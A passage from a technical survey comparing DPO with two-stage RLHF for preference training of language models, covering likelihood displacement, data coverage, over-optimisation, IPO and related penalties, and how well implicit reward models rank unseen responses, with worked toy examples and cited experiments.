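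They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. In their maze example, a reward model only needs to learn that a good path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy must learn which way to turn in every cell. If networks learn simple functions from less data, the reward stage will find a simple reward that fits the comparisons, and the policy stage then only has to find a policy that is optimal for that reward. Offline DPO instead searches all policies, including those that are optimal only for very complicated rewards.

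The difference comes from writing one token at a time. Suppose a response consists of an opening and an answer, and earns a reward of 2 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reference model answers correctly 90% of the time after a careful opening and 10% of the time after a hasty one. A reward model can ignore the opening completely. But the optimal policy weights each opening by the average of exp(r/β) over what the reference model would write next, which at β = 1 is

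- careful opening: 0.9 × e² + 0.1 = 6.75
- hasty opening: 0.1 × e² + 0.9 = 1.64

The policy must therefore multiply the odds of a careful opening by about 4.1. To do this, it has to learn both which answers are right and which answers each opening tends to lead to. The reward and the policy can each be derived from the other, but deriving the policy from the reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem, while deriving the reward from the policy requires only taking a logarithm.

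Some of the evidence supports this explanation directly. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries doesn't require much capacity. Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the advantage would vanish when judging and writing were equally hard. For two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, the second stage improved the win rate by at most about 1 point. It gave no improvement when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written reference summary. Judging a summary by this measure requires working out the reference, which the model could then output as its own summary.

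A reward model that had learned the metric badly could also explain the ROUGE-L result, because it too would fail to improve the policy. The study covers one family of small models and one main task, and nobody has a good way to measure how complicated a trained reward model is. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others. The hypothesis is testable because it predicts that the gap should disappear with enough human comparisons and grow on tasks that need longer plans.

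### Which model is the weaker one?

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) work out in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* which method produces the better policy when each network is limited in what it can represent. They assume unlimited comparisons of responses sampled from the reference model, raters whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and perfect optimisation. They score each policy by its expected true reward minus the KL penalty.

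| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Same result | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy can't** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

When the policy is limited but the reward model is not, RLHF still learns the right reward and finds the best policy the network can represent. The example with θ is such a case, and DPO scored 2.11 there to RLHF's 2.15, even with all pairs compared equally often. Shi, Song and colleagues prove that collecting new comparisons during training, as online DPO does, doesn't always close this gap. When the reward model is limited but the policy is not, the reward model's errors pass into the policy. DPO avoids these errors because it doesn't use a separate reward model.

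When the reward model and the policy are both limited but can express the same rewards, the two methods perform equally well, as in the equivalence theorem. Online DPO can outperform both here, because the reward model has to fit responses from the reference model, while online DPO can concentrate on responses from the current policy.

They tested these predictions on GPT-2-large, using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward and online DPO instead of the offline version. When they limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, RLHF did better than DPO. When they limited the reward model by training only its last block and output layer, DPO did better. With both limits, RLHF did worse, presumably because the reward model was more restricted than the policy. The results match the theory, but the restrictions were severe and the model has only 774 million parameters.

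With limited data, the methods can differ even when neither network is too weak. Shi, Song and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the first token's reward depends on only k of its d features. A reward model can exploit this sparsity. The policy can't, because its first-token probabilities also depend on what is likely to follow, which can involve every feature. With n comparisons, the squared error in the reward gaps is of order

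- (k log d)/n for the reward model
- d/n for DPO

With d = 1,000 features, of which k = 50 matter, k log d is about 345, so the reward model needs roughly a third as much data as direct training on pairs, ignoring constants.

The faster rate in this proof requires a search over which features matter, which is impractical when there are many. For a practical alternative, Shi, Song and colleagues prove an error bound of order √((k log d)/n), which in this example is larger than DPO's d/n once there are more than about 2,900 comparisons. Developers don't normally use either method to train a reward model. If the policy's log-ratios are instead linear in features of the whole response, the difference between DPO and fitting a reward first disappears.

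The experiment by Shi, Song and colleagues is more persuasive. They trained GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, labelled for either safety or general quality. With both kinds of label, the explicit reward model learned more from small samples than DPO's implicit reward did.

### Comparisons of DPO and RLHF in practice

Most comparisons of DPO with PPO change the reward model, the training samples and the optimiser at once. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) concludes that PPO with an explicit reward model can outperform DPO when carefully tuned, while DPO is more stable and needs less tuning. It relies on two 2024 studies, by Xu and colleagues and by Ivison and colleagues. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also reports that DPO did worse than PPO on HH-RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge.

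In the original DPO experiments, however, DPO beat PPO. Shi, Song and colleagues attribute this to a weak reward model, which was initialized from GPT-2-large and trained for only three epochs. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat PPO with the true reward. Their explanation fits later studies better. Xu and colleagues found RLHF stronger when the reward was perfect, and Ivison and colleagues found that it could outperform DPO with a good reward model.

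The size of the difference matters to developers because RLHF costs much more to run. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports that Ivison and colleagues gained about 2.5% by switching from DPO to PPO, but about 8% by using better preference data. Changes to the DPO loss can also have modest effects. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proposes a variant that, with Llama 3 8B, beat DPO by 0.55 percentage points on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark and by 3.7 on the harder prompts of Arena-Hard. Developers who already use DPO may therefore gain more from improving their preference data than from adding a reward model, at least when the reward is hard to learn or the budget is small.

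## What does the pairwise loss leave open about responses nobody compared?

The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's. Suppose raters in the toy case compare A with B any number of times but never see C. At β = 1, the loss reaches its minimum of 0.58 when the policy gives B 1.63 times A's probability, as every policy in the table does. The reference model scores 1.10 on the RLHF objective.

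| Probabilities of A, B, C | DPO loss | Expected reward | RLHF objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.36, 0.59, 0.05 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.58 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| 0.038, 0.062, 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.16 | −1.00 |

The policy in the last row gives the worst response nine times out of ten. The data can't rule it out, because no comparison links C to A or B. Whether training produces this policy depends on the starting model, the network's architecture and when developers stop training.

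If the policy had a separate adjustable score for each response, training from the reference model would raise B's score, lower A's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. That leads to the middle row, where C keeps its 20%. But a language model's responses share parameters and often tokens. If C opens with the same words as B, making those words more likely also makes C more likely, and a policy with few adjustable parameters may be unable to change the probabilities of A and B without changing C's. Stopping training early limits these unintended changes because the policy has less time to move away from the reference model.

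### When the chosen response loses probability

The loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected response falls by a larger factor. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the lost probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

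In their simplest experiment, a model answers with one token whether it agrees with a statement. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as a lower-case "yes" gained. Conflicting examples and long responses can't explain these drops, because each run used one prompt and one-token answers.

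Razin and colleagues trace the effect to how a language model scores tokens. The model turns the text so far into a hidden vector and scores each possible next token by the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens are similar, most of what they share cancels, and moving in the remaining direction may raise a third token's score more than either of theirs.

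Suppose each token has a two-dimensional vector that, for simplicity, stays fixed during training. If the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" is (1, 1), training moves the hidden vector in that direction.

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No (chosen) | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Never (rejected) | (−2, 0) | −2 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
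| Yes | (1, 1) | +2 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The odds of "No" over "Never" rise from 17 to about 126, so the loss falls. Most of the lost probability goes to "Yes".

For longer responses, the hidden vectors also matter. Let H_c be the sum of the hidden vectors that the model produces along the chosen response, and H_r the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

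CHES = ⟨H_c, H_r⟩ − ‖H_c‖²

where the angle brackets denote an inner product. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly, and the theory predicts more displacement. The derivation treats hidden vectors as if training could adjust each one freely, which is a large simplification. But the prediction held when Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback. Sets with higher CHES scores always produced larger falls in the chosen responses' probability, and those with low scores produced rises. The number of edits separating the two texts predicted almost nothing.

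### Training a model to refuse

Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests and tried to make them refuse more. They sampled two responses to each harmful prompt and labeled refusals as preferred over compliance. When both responses refused or both complied, they used a reward model to choose between them. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals.

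After DPO, Gemma 2B's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on new prompts. The only goal of the training was refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness doesn't explain the drop. Training only on pairs in which both responses complied also lowered refusal rates, so the drop comes from pairing two responses of the same kind.

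They tried three remedies:

- keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length
- adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response
- using human-labelled responses from a varied set of models instead of the model's own

All three prevented the drop, and filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did. But filtering worked only when it discarded at least 85% of the pairs. It seems less wasteful to collect pairs whose responses differ from the start, for example by pairing a refusal with a harmful answer. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, so displacement is probably harmless in many ordinary uses.

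### What the data have to cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) ask in *The Importance of Online Data* what the compared responses must include for a method to find a good policy. They assume developers sample those responses from the reference model. Global coverage means that, for some constant K, no policy gives any response more than K times its reference probability. In the toy case K is 5, because a policy that always answers C raises C's probability from 0.2 to 1.

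With global coverage, the shortfall in the RLHF objective after DPO is at most of order K√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on the reference model's responses. Without it, there is no guarantee. Their counterexample has three responses, one of which the reference model never gives. Suppose the implicit rewards of the other two are each too low by 0.1. At β = 1, the probabilities of those two add up to e^{−0.1}, or about 90.5%, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the response that nobody could have compared. At β = 0.1, the same error means 63% goes there. The KL penalty is infinite in both cases. They prove a similar result for IPO, a method related to DPO that uses win rates as rewards.

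Gopalan and colleagues object that it's unclear whether DPO training would ever output such a policy. A language model also gives every response some probability, so coverage never fails completely. But there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible responses of 200 tokens, so K must be at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which makes the guarantee too weak to be useful. If DPO works well on language models, it must be because of how networks generalise.

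RLHF needs only local coverage, which limits the same ratio for policies close to the reference model. RLHF calculates its KL penalty on the policy's own responses, so it penalizes a policy that shifts probability to C. For the policy with 90% on C, the penalty would be 1.16 at β = 1. DPO's loss has no such penalty, because it evaluates the policy only on responses in the dataset.

This protection depends on the reward model giving sensible scores to responses outside its training data. If it wrongly scored C at 5, RLHF at β = 1 would also put 89% on C. Song and colleagues therefore assume a limit on the reward model's scores, which developers often enforce by clipping or rescaling them. They also acknowledge that the constant for local coverage can be extremely large.

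Their remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples from the policy, which need no labels. With only A and B compared in the toy case, a small penalty would select about (0.30, 0.48, 0.22), the policy closest to the reference model among those with the lowest DPO loss. The penalty can't recover C's ideal probability of 0.05, but it keeps C far below 90%.

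On summaries of Reddit posts, a 2.8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 50.5% when trained with HyPO and 44.4% when trained with DPO. Its KL divergence from the reference model was also lower with HyPO, at 49 compared with 69. HyPO still did worse than published PPO results, so keeping the policy close to its reference doesn't explain all of online RLHF's advantage.

### When moving to unseen responses helps

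A fall in the chosen response's probability can also be an improvement. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, described by the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Their rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The published version has the two reward weights the wrong way round for its argument, so they are swapped here.) Raters compare only the first two responses. If the policy's log-probabilities are linear in the features, learning that the second response's reward is 4.5 higher than the first's implies that the third's is 4.5 higher than the second's. At β = 1, a policy that starts with equal probabilities lowers the second response's probability from 0.33 to 0.01, although raters usually chose it over the first, and raises the third's to 0.99.

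A simulation with 100 responses and 16 features gave the same pattern. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, which was missing from the comparisons, while the chosen responses became less likely. In another simulation the responses shared no features, and DPO still moved probability onto responses outside the data, whose rewards were random. Whether a drop in the chosen responses' probability signals failure therefore depends on whether the features through which the network generalises correlate with reward.

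### Unanimous labels and the KL penalty

The KL penalty can also fail to constrain the policy on pairs that raters did compare. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers a pair in which raters always choose the same response. Bradley-Terry can match a probability of 1 only with an infinite gap in reward. A larger β normally keeps the policy closer to the reference model, but an infinite reward gap requires an infinite log-ratio gap at any β, so the optimal policy never gives the rejected response.

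This can happen even when raters aren't unanimous. If they prefer A to B 80% of the time, three judgements will all favour A about half the time. Most datasets have only one judgement per pair, so every pair looks unanimous.

Two-stage RLHF uses the same labels, but Azar and colleagues argue that it overfits less because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. If the fitted reward gap between two responses is 3, the optimal policy at β = 1 multiplies the reference model's odds of choosing the higher-scoring one over the other by only e³, or about 20. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. Early stopping can replace some of it, but then the result depends on the number of training steps as well as on β.

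To remove the problem from the objective, Azar and colleagues write preference training in a general form:

maximise E[Ψ(P(y ≻ y′))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed distribution of opponents, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If raters follow Bradley-Terry and Ψ is the log-odds, this objective has the same solution as RLHF and DPO. The log-odds have no upper limit, and raising a win probability from 0.99 to 0.999 increases them as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.91. IPO sets Ψ(P) = P instead, so a response can gain at most 1.

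The resulting loss is simple. Let h be the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, without the factor β. In the form given by *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), IPO minimises the average of

(h − 1/(2β))²

For a pair with unanimous labels, the IPO loss is lowest at h = 1/(2β), which multiplies the reference model's odds by 1.6 at β = 1 and by 148 at β = 0.1. The IPO loss rises if h goes past this value, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling.

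IPO doesn't determine what happens to C, because h also depends only on the compared responses. Azar and colleagues prove that IPO's loss has a single best policy, assuming that the sampled responses include everything the reference model can produce. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that real datasets almost never contain enough comparisons to meet this assumption, so the optimum isn't unique and the KL penalty fails under IPO too. Razin and colleagues also found displacement when they replaced DPO with IPO.

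### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In RLHF, training a policy too hard against a learned reward makes its responses worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this by using one reward model in place of human raters and training a second on its labels. The policy's score from the first model could fall even as its score from the second rose.

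DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β and three methods: DPO, IPO and SLiC, which stops widening a pair's margin once it reaches a fixed size. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. With a weak KL penalty (low β), most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, then got worse while the KL divergence kept growing.

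The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO generally stayed closer to the reference model than the other methods, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with it showed little or no over-optimisation. This supports the argument about unanimous labels. However, smaller models trained with IPO still got worse, so the results don't support the statement in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) that IPO resolves DPO's over-optimisation. Correcting for response length didn't remove the pattern.

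Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how much the training problem leaves undetermined. Lower loss didn't reliably mean better summaries, so developers can't use the loss to find the best point to stop training. They need to test the policy's own responses during training.

A falling probability for chosen responses is also an unreliable sign that the model is getting worse. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO. If the reference model then produces responses with the same distribution, any change to the policy makes the chosen responses' average implicit reward negative, because this happens with any reference model's own responses. In the experiments, win rates improved at first as this average fell, and declined only after it had fallen further.

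### Other penalties

Another approach changes the function that turns probability ratios into rewards. In 2024, Huang and colleagues proposed a penalty based on the χ² divergence. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) lists it among methods based on the view that the shape of the implicit reward causes over-optimisation. The χ² divergence is the average of π/π_ref over the policy's responses, minus 1, so it grows much faster than KL when the policy gives high probability to a response that is unlikely under the reference model.

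Adding half the χ² divergence to the KL penalty, for example, changes the implicit reward from β log(π/π_ref) to

β · [π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)]

up to a prompt-level shift. At β = 1, raising a response's implicit reward by 5 from its starting value then requires multiplying its probability by about 4.5, rather than 148 under DPO. A few lucky labels would therefore do less to promote a rare response. But a pairwise loss with this reward still constrains only the responses in the pair. With A and B alone compared, C could again end up with 90%.

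Im and colleagues try to hold the rest of the distribution still. Their penalty is

λ · (log [(p_c + p_r) / (q_c + q_r)])²

where p_c and p_r are the policy's probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses, q_c and q_r are the reference model's, and λ sets the strength. It is zero when the pair's total probability is unchanged. In the toy case with A and B compared, the combined loss is lowest at (0.30, 0.50, 0.20), so C keeps its original probability.

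This reasoning applies only loosely to real text. Two long responses together hold a tiny share of all probability, and keeping that share constant does little to constrain the rest. Im and colleagues also replace each probability with its per-token geometric mean, because the raw values are too sensitive to length. In practice, the penalty mainly stops both responses from becoming less likely.

The penalty seems to do so by acting on a few tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B after DPO, most tokens' log-ratios lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each response was typically around −10, which means that token had become about 22,000 times less likely. The penalty has its largest gradient on such unlikely tokens, and it greatly reduced these extreme falls. If a few tokens account for much of the displacement, that would help explain why DPO can improve a model's responses while making the chosen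 ones less likely.

The table compares DPO with the penalised version, N-DPO, which also divides log-ratios by response length. Win rates are length-corrected and measured against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2. The benchmark columns give the average change from the reference model on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, N-DPO | Benchmarks, DPO | Benchmarks, N-DPO |
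| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 23.7% | 25.5% | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.7% | 25.0% | −3.3 | +3.0 |
| OLMo 7B | 9.0% | 9.9% | −1.6 | +0.7 |

In an ablation, the penalty helped beyond the effect of dividing by length. Adding an SFT term to DPO had prevented the loss of refusals in the earlier experiment, but here it cut Llama's win rate to 4.1%, below the reference model's 18.8%. The new penalty gave less consistent results with SimPO, a DPO variant whose reward uses no reference model. It raised OLMo's win rate from 5.2% to 8.7% but lowered its average benchmark score by about 4 points, and it slightly reduced the win rates of the other two models.

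## How well does the implicit reward rank responses it has not seen?

Training shapes the implicit reward using the pairs in the dataset, but the formula can score any response. To test how well it ranks unseen responses, researchers measure its ranking accuracy, which is the share of preference pairs held out of training in which the chosen response gets the higher score. A tie counts as half, so guessing gives 50%.

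Adding a prompt-level shift or changing β doesn't affect ranking accuracy, because neither changes the order of two responses to the same prompt. The highest possible accuracy is usually below 100% because raters are inconsistent. In the toy case, the true rewards agree with a Bradley-Terry rater on 73% of A–B comparisons, 73% of A–C and 88% of B–C, or 78% on average. A reward model that scores 75% on human labels may therefore be close to the highest possible accuracy or far below it, depending on how consistent the raters are.

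### Two ways to read a score from one network

A language model's backbone produces the hidden vectors described in the last section, and its output layer holds the token vectors that turn them into next-token scores.

An explicit reward model keeps the backbone and replaces the output layer with a single vector u. If h(x, y) is the hidden vector after the last token of the response, the reward is

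r_explicit(x, y) = ⟨u, h(x, y)⟩

The implicit reward keeps the output layer and adds up a log-ratio for every token:

r_implicit(x, y) = β Σ_t log [π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})]

Both kinds of model can start from the same network and train on the same pairs with the same loss. In that case, they differ only in how they turn the network's hidden vectors into a score, so one might expect them to rank new responses about equally well.

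### Ranking by probability

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) reported that most preference-trained models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets. However, they compared the policy's probabilities for the two responses, not its implicit rewards. On one dataset, Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter DPO model, gave the chosen response the higher probability in only 42% of pairs. Length explains part of this, because every extra token lowers a response's probability and chosen responses tend to be longer. Dividing log-probabilities by length raised the figure to 54%.

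Ranking responses by probability and by implicit reward can give different orders even after perfect training. In the toy case with β = 10, the optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.49 and B a probability of 0.33, so A ranks first by probability. Their implicit rewards are −0.12 and 0.88, which correctly rank B first. A is still more probable because the strong KL penalty makes the optimal policy keep most of the reference model's preference for A.

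Chen and colleagues prove that the policy gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one exactly when the DPO loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). Here c is the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response minus its log-probability for the chosen one. With β = 0.1 and c = 20, the loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.13 to meet this condition, but the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly as soon as the loss drops below 0.69.

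In practice, training rarely gets that far. Pythia 2.8B, trained with DPO, had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly by the time the validation loss reached its minimum, even though the gaps between implicit rewards grew throughout training. For four public models, the calculated ranking accuracy under perfect optimisation was typically 93% or more, compared with the 40% to 42% observed. The KL penalty therefore explains only a small part of the shortfall.

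Chen and colleagues consider ranking by probability more important in practice, because people sample from the policy, not the log-ratio. That is reasonable for predicting what the model will write. But their low figures don't show that the implicit reward ranks responses badly. Later studies measured directly how well it ranks them.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward model from the same three chat models, which had 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each reward model on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on new pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others.

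On new pairs from the training dataset, the implicit and explicit models did about equally well, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments. Across all tests on shifted data, the implicit models' accuracy was on average 3% lower than the explicit models', and at most 7% lower.

Switching datasets changes both the prompts and the responses, so Lin and colleagues also changed each one separately. They changed the prompts by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles that the same annotators had labelled. They changed the responses by keeping UltraFeedback's prompts and generating new answers with versions of Llama 3 8B. The implicit model did worse than the explicit one in both tests.

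The average gap is small, at 3%, and the two kinds of model were trained with different learning rates and numbers of passes through the data. But the direction of the gap was very consistent, which is surprising for two models that share nearly all their parameters.

### How one training step affects other responses

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) look for the cause by examining how a training step on one pair changes the reward of a different response. To simplify the algebra, they freeze the backbone, so training changes only u in the explicit model and only the token vectors in the implicit one.

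For an explicit model, a step on the pair (y_c, y_r) changes the reward of another response ȳ to a prompt x̄ by

η · g · ⟨h(x̄, ȳ), h(x, y_c) − h(x, y_r)⟩

where η is the learning rate and g is the usual weight, 1 − σ(gap). The reward of ȳ rises if its hidden vector is better aligned with that of the chosen response than with that of the rejected one. The words themselves matter only through the hidden vectors. Since hidden vectors tend to reflect meaning, two wordings of the same answer should gain or lose together.

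An implicit model behaves differently, and one-word answers are the simplest example. Suppose the model is trained to prefer "yes" to "no". A training step changes only the vectors for these two tokens. The table shows one step with invented numbers. Before the step, the four words have probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. In the explicit model, the step adds (1, 0) to u. In the implicit model, with β = 1, it raises the score of "yes" by 1 and lowers the score of "no" by 1.

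| Answer | Hidden vector after the answer | Change in explicit reward | Change in implicit reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes (chosen) | (1, 0) | +1.0 | +0.64 |
| no (rejected) | (−1, 0) | −1.0 | −1.36 |
| certainly | (0.8, 0.5) | +0.8 | −0.36 |
| nope | (−0.9, 0.4) | −0.9 | −0.36 |

The explicit model now ranks "certainly" above "nope", although neither word was in the training pair. In the implicit model, both words lose the same amount as probability shifts to "yes", so they stay tied however long training continues.

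Razin and colleagues prove a formal version of this, assuming a frozen backbone, one-token training responses, a small enough learning rate and a training set that both kinds of model can fit perfectly. Under these assumptions, the implicit model's accuracy is exactly 50% on any pairs made of tokens that were not among the training responses, however good the hidden vectors are. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly at least the pairs that u ranks correctly, where u is the shortest vector that gives every training pair a margin of at least 1.

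The exact tie depends on the backbone being frozen. In the earlier example of likelihood displacement, the hidden vector moved while the token vectors stayed fixed, and "Yes" became more likely although it was in neither response. Real training changes both the hidden vectors and the token vectors.

For longer responses, the change in implicit reward is a sum over every pairing of a token in the new response with a token in a training response. Each pairing contributes the inner product of the hidden vectors just before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient ρ. Pairings with the chosen response add to the reward, and pairings with the rejected response subtract from it. The coefficient is

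ρ = [1 if the tokens are the same, otherwise 0] − P(new token in the training token's place) − P(training token in the new token's place) + overlap

where the overlap multiplies the probabilities that the two contexts give each token and adds up the results. Suppose both contexts give "yes" a probability of 0.5, "sure" 0.4 and one other word 0.1, and the training token is "yes". Then ρ is 0.42 if the new token is also "yes", −0.48 if it is "sure", and −0.08 if it is a word that would never appear there. Raising the reward of "yes" can therefore hurt a synonym more than an irrelevant word, because synonyms compete for the same place in the sentence.

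With one-word answers to the same prompt, the rejected response cancels this extra penalty on synonyms, which is why "certainly" and "nope" tie. In longer responses, different words come before each token, so the effects may not cancel.

### Paraphrases and translations

Razin and colleagues first tested this on the simple task of agreeing or disagreeing with a statement. They wrote four agreeing responses, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four disagreeing ones, such as "My judgement: no". Starting from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, they trained both kinds of reward model on 80 prompts to prefer the agreeing responses. They trained all the parameters.

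The explicit and implicit models both ranked the original responses perfectly, even on 40 new prompts. When the responses were reworded, with pairs such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models still had an accuracy of 1.0. But the implicit models' accuracy was 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on the new ones.

The implicit models ranked the new wordings almost exactly backwards, whereas a model that had learned nothing about them would score about 0.5. The choice of wording may be partly responsible. All the reworded agreements begin with "My", as do half of the disagreements used in training, so training probably made "My" less likely as a first word. That fits the claim that implicit rewards depend on exact tokens, but other paraphrases might have given a much less extreme result.

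The larger experiments used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on either 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 pairs of solutions to maths problems. To test the chat models on new wordings, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. The table shows averages over the six models.

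| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | A different maths dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fifth row is the strongest evidence for their explanation. The implicit models ranked maths solutions almost perfectly in one dataset and barely better than chance in another, while the explicit models did well on both. The chat results are less clear. Rewording lowered the explicit models' score by 8.7 points and the implicit models' score by only 4.4, although the explicit models stayed ahead. Razin and colleagues attribute the implicit models' low score on ordinary chat pairs to the same cause, since new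 responses always use different words from the training responses.

In the third row, by contrast, the implicit models were about 10 points better at judging maths and code after training on chat. Nobody has explained this, and Razin and colleagues leave it to future work. In the last row, "comparable" means that both kinds of model did about as well as guessing.

Lin and colleagues found that explicit models nearly always did better on unfamiliar data, but they didn't test maths or code. The two studies disagree more about familiar data, where Lin and colleagues found no gap and Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points on chat. The small training sets may have contributed to that gap, since Shi, Song and colleagues found in experiments that explicit models learn more from few comparisons.

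### Is it because writing is harder than judging?

Another possible explanation starts from the idea that judging an answer is easier than writing one, as does the explanation Swamy and colleagues favour for policies. Raising the implicit reward of a correct answer also raises the probability of writing it, so an implicit reward model might have to learn to write correct answers as well as judge them.

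Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one even if it almost never generates a correct one. Multiplying the reference model's probability of each correct answer by e^{δ/β}, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives every correct answer an implicit reward exactly δ higher than every incorrect one. But this increases the total probability of answering correctly by a factor of at most e^{δ/β}. If δ equals β and the reference model answers correctly once in a billion attempts, the new policy does so fewer than three times in a billion.

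The proof shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. To test whether training does, the researchers used Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in general. The researchers trained Pythia 1B on 1,000 networks with 10 points each, pairing a valid route with an invalid one.

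On 200 new networks, the implicit models had an accuracy of 0.993 and the explicit models 0.980. The implicit models had learned to check routes but not to find them. When the researchers sampled one route from these models for each training and test network, none was a valid cycle.

This is good evidence that the need to generate responses isn't what makes implicit rewards inaccurate. The task also fits the token explanation, because every route uses the same ten numbers and the test contains no new wording. The result doesn't settle the dispute about policies, and Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generating responses may still explain why RLHF can produce better policies than DPO.

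The researchers also rejected two other explanations for the gap between implicit and explicit reward models. Implicit rewards use the hidden vectors at every token, which might be misleading before the response is complete, and they subtract the reference model's log-probability. But the gap remained when explicit models also used the hidden vectors at every token, and when implicit models had no reference model. The researchers then tried asking a language model whether a response is good and using the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This method was about as robust to new wording as an explicit reward model, even though its score is also a token probability. Unlike an implicit reward, it always uses the probability of the same token, computed after the model reads the whole response.

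### Reward-model benchmarks

The public leaderboard of *RewardBench* (2024) ranks explicit and implicit reward models together by accuracy on preference pairs. Razin and colleagues count *RewardBench* among the studies that found implicit models less accurate than explicit ones.

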